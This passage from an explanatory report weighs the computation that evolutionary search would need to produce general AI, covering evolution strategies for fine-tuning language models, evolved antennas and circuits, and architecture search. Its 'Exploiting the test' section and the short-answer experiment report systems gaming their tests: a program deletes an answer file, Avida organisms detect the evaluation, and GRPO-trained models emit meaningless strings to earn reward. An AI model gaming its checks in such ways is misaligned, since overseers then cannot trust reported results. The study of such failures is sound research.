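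Shulman and Bostrom thought a better search would save many orders of magnitude of computation, but they could not say whether that meant 5, 10 or 25. The table shows how much computation would remain after each saving, first for Cotra's total and then for Shulman and Bostrom's own count. Their 10^25 neurons are equivalent to 10^14 human brains, or 10^23 brain-years over a billion years.

| Orders of magnitude saved | Left of 10^41 FLOP | Time for all AI chips of late 2026 | Left of 10^23 brain-years |
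|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^36 | 300,000 years | 10^18 |
| 10 | 10^31 | 3 years | 10^13 |
| 25 | 10^16 | less than a microsecond | 0.01 |

The range runs from impossible to trivial, so the admission doesn't settle the argument from evolutionary algorithms. The top of the range looks too optimistic, though, because it allows only a hundredth of a brain-year. That is less than four days, and no human brain becomes intelligent that quickly. Raising even one simulated brain for twenty years would limit the saving to just under 22 orders of magnitude. A larger saving would require an artificial mind to learn with much less computation than a brain.

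### How much selection adds to a genome

One way to see how slowly selection works is to count the information it adds to a genome. In his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, the physicist David MacKay models a genome as G sites, each holding either a good or a bad variant. An animal's fitness is its number of good sites. In every generation the population produces twice as many offspring as there is room for, and the fitter half survive. MacKay counts each additional good site as one bit of information.

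Without sex, all new variation comes from mutation, and two good mutations that arise in different animals cannot come together in one descendant. The population then gains at most about one bit per generation. With sex, offspring mix the sites of both parents, and the gain is much larger:

bits per generation ≈ 0.62 × √(G × f × (1 − f))

Here f is the fraction of sites that are already good. The square root is the standard deviation that fitness would have if every site varied independently. Discarding the less fit half raises the average fitness by about 0.62 times that amount.

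For a genome with 10^8 sites, half of them good, the square root is 5,000, so the population gains about 3,100 bits in a generation. Making every site good would take roughly 25,000 generations, compared with 50 million at one bit per generation. But a population of a million has two million offspring in each generation, so the gain per offspring is still less than two-thousandths of a bit.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, rejects MacKay's larger figure. Worden's 1995 model gave a limit of about one bit per generation, with or without sex. MacKay attributed the difference to how Worden defined fitness, as an absolute chance of having children rather than success relative to competitors. Worden replies that this hardly affects his result. He blames MacKay's assumption that each site adds to fitness regardless of the others, which he calls "absurd".

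*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an essay on the blog LessWrong, uses deaths to calculate a limit on how much information selection can add per generation. If two parents have sixteen children and only two of those reproduce, selection has halved the possibilities three times, which makes three bits. The essay puts the limit for mammals at about one bit and points out that much of this goes into protecting existing genes from new mutations. Its author later tested MacKay's result with a small simulation. The information the population could maintain did not grow with the square root of the genome's length, though the author did not fully understand why the program behaved this way.

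The additive assumption is plausible for small changes, since animal breeders predict the results of selection quite well by adding up the effects of genes. It is much less safe over hundreds of millions of years, because a gene that helps to build one kind of brain may be useless in another. MacKay's figure is therefore best treated as an upper limit. If our ancestors' generations lasted about half a year on average, there have been roughly a billion since the first neurons. At the lower figure of one bit per generation, selection added at most 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, to our genome. On Cotra's estimate, each of those bits took 10^32 FLOP.

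### What gradients could save

Gradient descent gets much more information from each trial. A program runs the network forwards on some examples to measure the error, then works backwards, using calculus, to calculate how each parameter affects it. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the program can calculate which way to move every parameter with roughly the computation of three scorings. If it could only score candidates, it would have to change the parameters one at a time to get the same information, and a network with a billion parameters would need a billion scorings.

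The contrast is most extreme in MacKay's model, where the gradient of the fitness function points toward the good variant at every site, so a single step could replace the 25,000 generations. On real problems, a gradient is valid only for small steps, so training takes many thousands of them. A gradient also exists only where the score changes smoothly with the parameters, and the number of offspring an animal leaves does not change smoothly with its genes.

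Cotra's genome anchor gives a rough idea of how much computation gradients might save. It assumes that developers have to find about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes (7.5 × 10^8), for a system that performs ten times as many operations per second as a brain. Epoch AI explains in a summary of her report that the genome anchor, unlike the evolution anchor, assumes gradients can search the possible designs much more efficiently than evolution did. Its median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, seven and a half orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor's median of 10^41 FLOP.

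That saving comes from running far fewer trials, though each takes far more computation. If Cotra's worms live for about three days each, her evolutionary history contains about 4 × 10^31 lives, which is within the computer scientist Eric Baum's estimate of 10^30 to 10^40 creatures in the whole history of life. The genome anchor implies about 10^10 trials if each lasts a year, or 13 for every byte of the genome. Gradients would thus cut the number of trials by more than 21 orders of magnitude. But simulating a year of a human-sized mind takes about 10^14 times as much computation as simulating a worm's life, which offsets most of that reduction.

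Cotra assumed this saving by taking the relationship between parameters and data from ordinary machine learning, where a program can compute the gradient directly. To do that for something like a genome, a program would have to trace how each number affected a mind's behaviour after years of growth and learning, and nobody has done this on anything like the required scale. Cotra also shifted her estimate upwards, partly because existing AI systems look so little like a genome. Even if the figure of 3 × 10^33 FLOP is right, that much computation would take all the AI chips of late 2026 a thousand years.

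### Estimating a gradient from scores alone

Evolution strategies can estimate a gradient without calculus. They score many random variations of a network and combine the results. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the standard form:

ĝ = (1 / (N × σ)) × Σ f(θ + σ × ε_i) × ε_i

θ_new = θ + α × ĝ

- θ is the list of the network's d parameters.
- ε_i is a list of d random numbers, drawn afresh for each variant i from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
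- σ is the noise scale, which sets how far the variants lie from θ.
- f is the fitness function, N is the number of variants, and Σ means adding up over all of them.
- ĝ is the estimated gradient, and α is the size of the step.

Suppose a search has one parameter, θ = 2, and its fitness is −θ². With σ = 0.1 and two variants, ε = 1 and ε = −1, the scores are −4.41 and −3.61. The formula gives (−4.41 + 3.61) / 0.2 = −4, the same slope that calculus gives. The search therefore lowers θ, which raises fitness.

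With many parameters the estimate becomes very noisy. Each variant changes all d parameters at once but returns a single score, so the program can't tell which changes deserve the credit. If the fitness function is nearly straight over the distance that the variants cover, and the program subtracts the unperturbed network's score from each result, the ratio of noise to signal in the estimate is

√((d + 1) / N).

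The noise is as large as the signal when the number of variants (N) is about equal to the number of parameters (d). With four million parameters and 10,000 variants, the noise is twenty times as large as the signal. A search can still make progress by taking small steps, because the noise averages out over time while the signal accumulates. In the worst case, though, it needs about d/N times as many steps as gradient descent.

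The noise scale σ must also shrink as networks grow. A random change to d parameters has a length of about σ√d, so the same σ moves a larger network further. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the gradient estimate approaches the true gradient if σ falls faster than 1/√d, and that for some ordinary fitness functions it becomes uselessly large if σ falls more slowly. If σ falls fast enough, evolution strategies in a very large network amount to gradient descent with added noise.

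### Evolving network weights in 2017

Until 2017, most researchers assumed that the noise made evolution useless for networks with millions of parameters. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI then tested evolution strategies against reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its network to make the rewarded ones more likely. Their method taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine. The speed rose almost in proportion to the number of cores because the machines exchanged very little data. Each machine could regenerate the others' random changes from a shared list of seeds, so they exchanged only the scores.

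On Atari video games, evolving networks for an hour on 720 cores gave results comparable to a day of training with A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method. The evolved networks scored higher than A3C on 23 games and lower on 28. Evolution needed three to ten times as much game data, but about a third as much computation for a given amount of data, partly because it had no backward pass.

Later that year, Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber showed that an even simpler method, a genetic algorithm, could work. It kept 1,000 networks, each with more than four million parameters, and made offspring by adding random noise to copies of the best ones. It didn't use recombination or estimate the gradient. The researchers compared it on 13 Atari games with evolution strategies and two reinforcement-learning methods, DQN and A3C. A3C got the best score on four games, and the other three methods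 on three each. Training the genetic algorithm took about four hours on one desktop computer, compared with days for DQN. But on some games even random search beat the established methods, which suggests that good solutions to those games were common.

These experiments compared evolution with reinforcement learning, which also lacks an exact gradient. A game's score is not a smooth function of the network's parameters, so reinforcement learning has to estimate from noisy trials which changes would help. Image recognition is a harder test for evolution because the gradient can be calculated directly. In 2017, Xingwen Zhang, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley tried evolution strategies on image recognition with a network of about three million parameters. They found that the strategies could approximate ordinary gradient descent only when the population was large enough.

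### Fine-tuning language models

Developers pretrain a language model on a large amount of text, then fine-tune it for particular kinds of work, often with reinforcement learning. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to use evolution strategies to fine-tune all the parameters of models with billions of parameters. In each step, they made 30 copies of the model with random changes to their parameters, scored the copies' answers, and moved the model towards the changes that scored above average.

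Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared evolution strategies with two widely used reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that some of the models solved.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
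| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods used the same number of puzzle evaluations. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning settings separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolutionary run, so the comparison somewhat favored reinforcement learning. In most cases, evolution strategies matched reinforcement learning's performance with less than a fifth of the evaluations.

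In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving short answers. Unless they added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which earned the reward without answering the question. Evolution strategies never did this, even without a penalty. They suggest this is because the method rewards a whole neighbourhood of similar models, and a trick that works for one set of parameters often fails for its neighbours. They also point out that reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every word, so noise builds up over a long answer, whereas an evolutionary variant is random only once, when the program changes its parameters.

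The neighbourhood explanation is hard to reconcile with the proof by Sarkar and colleagues. If the noise is small enough for the method to follow the ordinary gradient, averaging over a neighbourhood should make almost no difference. Perhaps the noise in these experiments was larger than that. Qiu and colleagues say they have no direct evidence for their explanation.

### Larger populations at lower cost

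Thirty variants is a small population, and a large one is awkward to run on AI chips. These chips are fastest when they apply the same matrix of parameters to many inputs at once, but in a standard evolution strategy every variant has its own matrix. Sarkar and colleagues designed a method called EGGROLL to get around this. For a matrix M with m rows and n columns, they build each random change from two narrow matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, both with only r columns:

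E = (1 / √r) × A × Bᵀ

where Bᵀ is B turned on its side. With r = 1, a change to a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 takes 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The chip can multiply all the inputs by the shared matrix M in one operation, then add a small correction for each variant. For a model with a billion parameters and a large population, this made training over a hundred times faster, reaching 91% of the speed at which the chip could simply run the model.

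Each change can move a matrix only in a very restricted way, but the sum of thousands of different changes is unrestricted. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, estimated how much noise the simplification adds. With r = 1 and a matrix 4,096 wide, they estimate that the variance is 0.098% higher than with full random changes. They also introduced a variation that scores each random change once rather than in both directions. In 14 fine-tuning experiments on models with up to 14 billion parameters, with equal training time, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 and significantly worse in none.

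Sarkar and colleagues tested EGGROLL on RWKV-7, a family of language models that use little memory per answer. With the same chip and the same amount of time, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% on Countdown when trained with EGGROLL, compared with 23% with GRPO. After 12 hours of EGGROLL training on 32 chips, a model with 14 billion parameters improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 problems. On another competition, HMMT, it rose only from 11% to 13%. GRPO needed more memory than was available for a model of that size, so there was no GRPO result to compare with.

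The advantage over reinforcement learning may be smaller than these results suggest. RWKV-7 suits EGGROLL unusually well because the memory it saves leaves room for more variants. In the Countdown test, EGGROLL ran 1,024 answers at a time, against 64 for GRPO. When Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally. This seems to conflict with the large margins that Qiu and colleagues found on the same family of models, and it suggests that some of those margins came from the choice of task or from weak reinforcement-learning runs.

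Immanuel Abdi and colleagues reported a different problem in January 2026. In their experiments, evolution strategies came close to GRPO on mathematics and reasoning, but the models lost much more of their earlier abilities. The evolutionary updates were far larger overall and affected many more parameters. The noise formula predicts this, because most of each update is random movement unrelated to the task. In the short-answer experiment, however, evolution strategies kept the model closer to its original behaviour than GRPO did, so the amount of forgetting probably depends on the task and on how long training continues.

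Evolution strategies have a clearer advantage where gradient descent can't be applied directly. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL to networks whose units either fire or stay silent, as neurons do. The output of such a unit jumps instead of changing smoothly, so it has no useful gradient, and researchers who want to use gradient descent have to approximate one.

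### Why thirty variants can be enough

By the noise formula, a population of 30 should be far too small for a model with seven billion parameters, because the noise is about 15,000 times as large as the signal and each step is almost entirely random. Previous work had used far larger populations on far smaller networks. Qiu and colleagues give a population of 10,000 for OpenAI's 2017 experiments, while Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440, the number of processor cores.

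The most likely explanation is that most of the random movement has no effect. A pretrained model has a huge number of parameters, but only a few combinations of them make much difference to a given task. In 2021 Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model by adjusting only 200 numbers, which a fixed random rule spread across all its parameters. On one task, the model reached 90% of the score it gets with full fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this low "intrinsic dimension" may be why their small populations worked.

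Sadhika Malladi and colleagues made the idea more precise in 2023, when they introduced MeZO, a method that fine-tunes language models by trying one random change per step in both directions. Noise does harm in directions where the score bends sharply, because the search then has to take smaller steps. In directions where the score is nearly flat, noise barely changes the score. The slowdown therefore depends on the number of sharply curved directions, r, rather than the total number of parameters. If r is 300 and the search tries 30 variants per step, it needs about ten times as many steps as gradient descent.

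Each of the 30 variants also answers many questions, so its score is fairly reliable. The search starts from a model that gradient descent has already trained on a large share of what people have written. That model usually has the desired ability in some form, so fine-tuning only has to make it more dependable. None of this would help an evolutionary search that started with random networks.

### Pretraining from scratch

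Sarkar and colleagues also tried pretraining, which is closer to what evolving a mind would require. They built a small recurrent language model and evolved it to predict text one character at a time. The model uses only 8-bit whole numbers, so ordinary gradient descent could not train it directly. They varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576 while keeping the amount of text per step fixed, and small populations did much worse.

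The largest population reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better. A transformer with the same number of layers and the same width reached 3.58. But the evolutionary run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the researchers trained the transformer with plain gradient descent rather than the improved versions that developers normally use. Both results are very poor. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, scores about 1.2 bits per byte on the Pile, the larger collection of text from which the training data came.

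No published work reports a competitive language model pretrained by evolution. The experiment does show that extra computation can partly make up for a shortage of text, because a larger population learns more from the same examples. That could become useful if developers run out of good data while they still have chips to spare.

The population size makes the method look hard to scale. A network with six layers of this width has roughly five million parameters, so the largest population had about one variant for every five parameters, and the noise was only about twice the signal. Keeping the same ratio for a model with a hundred billion parameters would take twenty billion variants per step. Fewer would be enough if pretraining, like fine-tuning, depended on a small number of directions, but small populations did poorly, which suggests that it depends on many more.

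## Evolved antennas, circuits and other designs measured against human engineers

Evolutionary algorithms have been far more successful at engineering design than at training language models from scratch. Since the 1990s they have produced antennas, circuits and formulas that match or beat the work of specialists. In nearly all these cases, people chose the kind of design to search for and wrote a precise test for it. The results are therefore good evidence that evolution works as an engineering tool, but much weaker evidence that it could produce a mind.

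### The ST5 antenna

In March 2006 NASA launched Space Technology 5 (ST5), three satellites, each about half a metre across, that measured how solar activity affects Earth's magnetic field. Each carried an antenna designed by an evolutionary algorithm. According to Linden, Hornby and colleagues, the antenna was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz, receive at 7,209 MHz, weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm wide and 15 cm high. It also had to meet two performance requirements that were hard to combine:

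- Gain measures how strongly an antenna transmits or receives in a given direction. ST5 needed at least 0 dBic, the gain of an ideal antenna that works equally well in all directions, at every angle between 40° and 80° from the vertical.
- The voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR) measures how much of the signal bounces back where the antenna joins its cable. A ratio of 1 means no reflection. The limits were 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving.

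In *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) considered only designs with four identical arms, based on past experience with wire antennas. The algorithm evolved one arm, and the software added three rotated copies. A small program with four commands encoded the arm. One command added a straight piece of wire, and the other three turned the direction of the next piece about the x, y or z axis. The program had a tree structure, so an arm could branch. A separate algorithm evolved unbranched arms as lists of coordinates, with 12 numbers for an arm of four segments.

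For the branching arms, the fitness function multiplied three penalties, and the algorithm tried to make the result as small as possible:

F = VSWR penalty × gain penalty × outlier penalty

The VSWR penalty rose steeply when the ratio exceeded the limits, and stopped falling once the ratio was down to 1.1. The gain penalty was the sum of the shortfalls below a target of 0.5 dBic, sampled every 5°. The target was slightly higher than the mission required, to allow for errors in the simulation. The outlier penalty counted the points where the gain was too low.

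The team simulated the antennas with the NEC4 program. The satellite was too large to simulate quickly, so they replaced it with an infinite metal surface during the search and checked the best designs on a surface of the right size and shape. The software also scored each branching design several times, with small random changes to its angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. This favoured antennas that would still work despite small manufacturing errors.

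The search for unbranched arms kept 50 designs, replaced half of them in each generation and stopped after at most 100 generations, so one run tested about 2,500 antennas. Lohn and colleagues give no computing time, but Comisky, Yu and Koza (2000) evolved a different antenna with the same family of simulators in 22 hours on a computer cluster. Their run used about 2.8 × 10^16 processor cycles. Even at one FLOP per cycle, that is more than 24 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

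The human competitor was the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, which had won the contract for the mission's antennas against several other bidders. It designed a quadrifilar helix, made of four wires wound into a spiral.

| | Contractor's helix | Evolved antennas |
|---|---|---|
| Work to design and build a prototype | 5 person-months | 3 person-months |
| Required gain pattern | not strictly met | met |
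| Phasing circuit | needed | not needed |
| Efficiency of a pair on a model satellite | 38% | 93% |

The comparison is less clear-cut than it looks in the table, because the two teams had different targets. The mission managers had also issued a "desired" pattern, with stronger gain towards the horizon, and were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to it. The contractor aimed for that pattern, and the managers found the helix acceptable. The evolutionary team aimed only for the formal requirement. Its prototype's measured VSWR was slightly over the limits, which the team attributed to the test equipment.

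The team's own assessment also became more favourable over time. Lohn, Hornby and Linden called their antennas "comparable in performance" to the contractor's in a 2004 prize entry and again in *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (2008). Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, wrote that both of the original evolved antennas "outperformed" the helix.

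The redesign was arguably more impressive. While the first evolved antenna was in testing, NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, so the antenna also needed some gain within 40° of the vertical. A design with four identical arms has no gain straight up, so the engineers restricted the search to a single unbranched arm and replaced the outlier penalty with a penalty for uneven gain. They had a new antenna in less than a month, and three copies flew until the end of June 2006. Once the encoding and simulator existed, changing the specification took little extra work.

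Lohn and colleagues did not try to compare evolution with other search methods, so the antennas do not show that it was the best one. For a later NASA communications satellite, the same group used evolutionary algorithms to find starting designs, then improved them by hill climbing, which makes random changes to a single design and keeps the improvements. Another evolutionary algorithm then made minor adjustments to the best design.

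### The tone-discriminating chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit without a simulator. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire by loading new settings. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock, but the circuit had no clock and no external parts. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, so the cells had to measure periods about a hundred thousand times longer than their own delays, which many people thought was impossible.

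*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an algorithm that could use 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, with 1,800 bits specifying what each cell did and how the cells were connected. The algorithm started with 50 random bit strings. To score one, the computer loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each of two tones in random order, and measured the average output voltage. Fitness was essentially the difference between the averages for the two tones. At five seconds per circuit, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. Thompson was busy with another project in the meantime, so the run took none of his time.

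Designing the test took work. An earlier fitness function, which considered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a digital 0 and 1, had failed because it didn't reward small improvements. The successful version still needed calibration, because without it, circuits that copied the input to the output got a small positive score and the population never improved on them.

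The best circuit in the initial population produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input, and by generation 2,800 the only remaining fault was rapid flickering during the 10 kHz tone. The last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed as many as he could at constant values without harming performance. Only 32 had to stay active, and some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. Fixing one of them badly damaged the circuit, even though no other cell used the value it computed. He suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Selection acted on all of the cells' electrical behaviour, not just the digital switching that the chip's makers intended.

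This also made the circuit fragile. It worked perfectly over the 10°C temperature range that occurred during evolution, but its output became unsteady when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. When he loaded the circuit onto a different part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population was within 0.1% of perfect in the new location, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed testing every circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, the same idea as including random manufacturing errors in the antenna search.

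No engineer tried the task under the same restrictions. Thompson thought a human design would have needed much more silicon, but admitted that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". The experiment shows that evolution can find designs that engineers would not consider, but it does not show how well a determined engineer would have done.

### Patents and prizes

To judge such results by a standard other than the researcher's own opinion, Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, calls a result human-competitive if it meets at least one of eight criteria:

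- (A) It was patented in the past, improves on a patented invention, or would be patentable today.
- (B) It is at least as good as a result that a peer-reviewed journal published as new science.
- (C) It is at least as good as a result in an archive run by an international panel of experts.
- (D) It is publishable as new science, regardless of how it was produced.
- (E) It is at least as good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made steady progress.
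- (F) It is at least as good as something that was considered an achievement when first discovered.
- (G) It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- (H) It wins or holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

By 2010 Koza knew of 76 results from genetic programming that qualified. They vary a great deal. One is a football program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at the 1998 RoboCup. Others reproduce patented inventions, mostly in electronics:

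| Evolved result | Year | Human inventor and patent date |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder filter | 1996 | George Campbell, 1917 |
| Crossover filter | 1996 | Otto Zobel, 1925 |
| Section of an amplifier | 1996 | Sidney Darlington, 1953 |
| Elliptic filter | 1999 | Wilhelm Cauer, 1934 and 1936 |
| Circuit equivalent to Philbrick's | 1999 | George Philbrick, 1956 |
| Feedback controller | 2000 | Albert Callender and Allan Stevenson, 1939 |

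These matches are real achievements, because the algorithm had no patented circuit to copy. Most of the evolved designs that did the same job as a patented device were different enough not to infringe the patent. But the original inventors also had to realise that such a device was possible and worth having. Decades later, researchers already knew what behaviour they wanted and could specify it in a fitness function.

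*Human-Competitive Evolvable Hardware Created by Means of Genetic Programming* extends the comparison to six analog circuits patented since 2000. Koza and two colleagues also evolved rules for tuning industrial controllers that outperformed the widely used Ziegler-Nichols rules, and received a US patent for them in 2005.

Koza observed that many successful projects used representations that engineers in the field already used. In those cases, people had supplied much of the relevant knowledge before the search began. He also found that results became more numerous and more intricate as computers got faster, and he expected this to continue.

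Since 2004 an annual competition, the Humies, has awarded prizes for human-competitive results from evolutionary computation. The organisers' list, *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present*, gives these recent winners:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | A method for combining the knowledge of many human experts | AutoNumerics-Zero, which finds short programs for mathematical functions |
| Silver | LLaMEA, in which a language model helps to write optimisation algorithms | A study of how marine life changed about 34 million years ago, based on microfossils |
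| Bronze | Settings for cochlear implants; drug crystals that are easier to press into tablets | Smaller circuits for quantum search; readable programs that control an agent from images |

The Humies' organisers cut the criteria from eight to four in 2026. The *Call For Entries* now requires a patentable new invention, a new scientific result in a peer-reviewed journal, a better solution than the latest human one to a problem of indisputable difficulty, or victory in a regulated competition. Reinventing Campbell's filter or finishing mid-table at RoboCup would no longer qualify. But a new invention or journal article can still qualify without beating any human design. Researchers also choose which successes to enter, so the prizes don't show how often similar projects fail.

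### A shorter program for the exponential

*AutoNumerics-Zero* (Real, Rossini and colleagues, 2023), the 2026 gold medallist, evolved programs to approximate functions such as 2^x, aiming for high accuracy with few operations. Computers cannot calculate these functions directly, so they approximate them by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Mathematicians have worked on such approximations for centuries, which provides an unusually clear human baseline.

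The search started with empty programs. Mutations inserted a random operation, deleted one, or reconnected two steps at random. For each new program, an inner search tuned the numerical constants. The software then compared the program's outputs on sample inputs with correct answers from a slower method and recorded the largest error. The runs used 100 to 10,000 processes for one to four days. The search used no language model, and its mutations contained no mathematical knowledge.

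One of the evolved programs calculates 2^x to 14 significant figures in ten operations, which makes it over a million times more accurate than any previously known approximation of the same length. A standard Taylor polynomial with ten operations only reaches the fifth power of x and gives about four significant figures. A program can do better partly because it can store an intermediate value and reuse it. For example, squaring a stored polynomial doubles its highest power with a single multiplication.

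Real and colleagues tested every established method they could identify, including one from 1955 designed to save operations, and proved limits on the errors of their best programs. This comparison is much stronger than one against a single contractor's antenna. But mathematicians had mostly wanted methods that could reach any accuracy given enough operations, while the evolved programs only had to be accurate enough for ordinary computer arithmetic. People also supplied a standard technique that extends an approximation between 0 and 1 to all other numbers. The researchers don't claim that evolution would outperform existing methods for every function.

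### Exploiting the test

An evolutionary algorithm keeps whatever scores well, even if it does something quite different from what the programmer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts that Joel Lehman and colleagues assembled, has many examples:

- A system for repairing software had to fix a faulty sorting program. It evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.
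- In another repair task, the test compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. The evolved program deleted the file and produced no output, so the test found no difference.
- A controller for stopping aircraft as they land applied such a large force that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. The controller got a nearly perfect score for a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft.
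- In a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one program made moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.
- In Avida, Charles Ofria tried to eliminate mutants that reproduced faster by testing each one in isolation. The population evolved to stop reproducing when it received the inputs used in the test.

The contributors had reason to pick their most surprising stories, so we can't tell from the collection how common such failures are. But similar failures occurred with Karl Sims's creatures, which gained energy from rounding errors, and with the controller that stopped monsters from firing in a learned model of a shooting game. Fixing one flaw often isn't enough, because the search may then find another.

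The tone-discriminating chip is a partial exception. It exploited effects that its makers had not intended anyone to use, but the test measured the chip's actual output, so a high score meant that the circuit worked, at least on that part of that chip.

Successful projects had ways to catch false successes. The antenna team allowed a margin for simulation errors, added random manufacturing faults and measured the finished antenna in a test chamber. Real and colleagues could prove that their best programs were accurate for every input in the range. Both teams could make these checks because they knew exactly what a correct result was.

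### Cheap tests and small designs

The successful searches had quick, reliable tests and fairly compact encodings. Linden and colleagues ran up to 25 million evaluations for the later NASA antenna in the table before the final adjustments.

| Design | What the search could vary | Test | Amount of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST5 antenna, unbranched arms | About 12 numbers | Simulation of radio waves | About 2,500 designs per run |
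| Later NASA antenna | Sizes and spacing of crossed wires | Simulation of radio waves | Up to 25 million evaluations |
| Tone-discriminating chip | 1,800 bits | Five seconds on the chip | 250,000 evaluations |
| Program for 2^x | The program's operations and constants | Comparison with known answers | 100–10,000 processes for 1–4 days |

These search spaces are large, though small compared with the search space for a mind. The chip experiment tried 250,000 of the roughly 10^542 possible strings of 1,800 bits, and it succeeded because the fitness function rewarded gradual improvement. The human genome has about three million times as many bits as each of these strings.

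Testing a candidate mind would take much longer than testing a circuit. Simulating a brain for twenty years at 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Doing that 250,000 times would occupy all the AI chips of late 2026 for about three weeks at peak speed, and doing it 25 million times would occupy them for about five years. That isn't completely out of reach, but those numbers of trials were enough to design only one small circuit or one antenna, and a search for a general intelligence would presumably need far more.

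A shorter test would require less computation, as Shulman and Bostrom suggested, but it would also be easier to exploit. General AI has to match people in virtually all cognitive domains, including work whose quality may only become clear after months or years. Any practical test covers a small sample of this, and a long search will tend to find candidates that do well on the sample without being generally capable. Varying the tasks helps, but somebody still has to score them correctly, and nobody can measure general intelligence as directly as engineers can measure an antenna's gain in a test chamber.

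The test would also have to reward progress long before a candidate became intelligent. The chip experiment failed when small improvements didn't raise the score, and no Avida population evolved the hardest logic function when only that function earned a reward. Engineers can recognize a slightly better antenna, but they know much less about which early abilities would eventually lead to general intelligence.

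Many components of AI systems are much easier to test. A programmer can time a piece of code or measure how accurately a small neural network classifies images. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, has used such measurements to improve chips and data centres. Engineers can therefore use evolution for the parts of an AI system that have good tests, and rely on gradient descent and human design for the rest.

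## Searching for neural network architectures and learning rules

Small neural networks are among the parts of an AI system that are easy to test, and researchers have used evolutionary algorithms to design them since the late 1980s.

In most of this work, the search chooses the architecture, meaning the types of layer and the connections between them, and gradient descent trains the weights. Gradient descent can't directly decide whether to add a layer, because a network either has the layer or doesn't, so there is no slope to follow. Some researchers have also searched for learning rules, the formulas that turn gradients into changes to the weights.

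### The cost of testing an architecture

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide every method of this kind into three parts:

- The search space here consists of architectures.
- The search strategy decides which architecture to try next. It may be an evolutionary algorithm, reinforcement learning or random choice.
- The performance estimate predicts how accurate an architecture will be. The simplest way to get one is to train the network and test it.

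Estimating performance takes nearly all the computation. If a search trains 20,000 networks for four hours each, it needs 80,000 GPU-hours, or more than nine years on a single GPU. The search then discards the trained weights of nearly all the networks.

Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, avoided most of this cost by making the candidates share weights. Their method, ENAS, builds one large network that contains every architecture in the search space as a subset of its connections. Each operation in the large network has a single set of weights, which every architecture that includes the operation uses. The program alternates between two steps:

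1. It samples architectures and trains the shared weights that they use.
2. It keeps the weights fixed, scores many architectures on small batches of validation images, and adjusts a controller network so that it picks better ones.

At the end, the program trains only the best architecture from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU. By Pham and colleagues' figures, an earlier search on the same image task had taken 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours, at least 2,000 times as much.

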